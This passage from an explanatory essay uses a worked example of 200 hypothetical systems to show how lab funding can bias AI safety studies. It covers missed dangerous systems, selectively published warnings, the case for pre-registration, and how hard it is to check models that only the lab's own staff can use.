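The results can be worked out from a hypothetical 100 safe systems and 100 dangerous ones. Independent researchers would call 90 of the safe systems and 20 of the dangerous ones safe, so 90 of their 110 reassuring studies, or 82%, would be right. Lab-funded researchers would call 95 of the safe systems and 50 of the dangerous ones safe, so 95 of their 145 reassuring studies, or 66%, would be right. A reassuring lab-funded study is still some evidence of safety, because only 50% of the systems were safe to begin with.

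The funded researchers' warnings would be about as reliable as the independent researchers'. They would warn about 50 dangerous systems and five safe ones, so 91% of their warnings would be right, compared with 89% for the independent researchers. But they would miss half of the dangerous systems, while the independent researchers would miss a fifth. Most of the damage from the funding comes from the dangerous systems that funded researchers don't warn about.

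Running more funded studies only partly makes up for this. A finding of "safe" from an independent study multiplies the odds of safety by 90/20, or 4.5, while one from a funded study multiplies them by 95/50, or 1.9. Two such findings from funded studies would multiply the odds by about 3.6, still less than one from an independent study, and only if the two studies' errors are unrelated. Two teams that use the same lab's data and tests will probably miss the same problems.

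The lab might also withhold some results. If it published every reassuring study and half of the warnings, the published warnings would still be right 91% of the time. An unpublished study would then be a bad sign, because the lab would be withholding only warnings. Readers could infer this only if they knew the study existed, which is a good reason to make labs register studies before starting them.

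The result for warnings depends on the lab disliking them. Suppose instead that warnings benefit the lab, and that funded researchers wrongly call 30% of safe systems dangerous while still catching half of the dangerous ones. Then 80 of the 200 systems would get a warning, and only 50 of those warnings, or 63%, would be right. A warning that could cost the lab sales therefore deserves more trust than one that makes its technology sound impressive.

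Readers should also adjust the error rates for the kind of study, since company funding seems to skew some kinds, such as observational drug studies, much more than others. Chen and colleagues used public tests of misbehaviour, so other researchers can try to repeat their work. A lab's assurance about a model that only its own staff can use is much harder to check. Chesterman and Loy argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that universities find it increasingly difficult to examine or challenge such systems. Many of these systems may have no independent study to compare with the lab's own.
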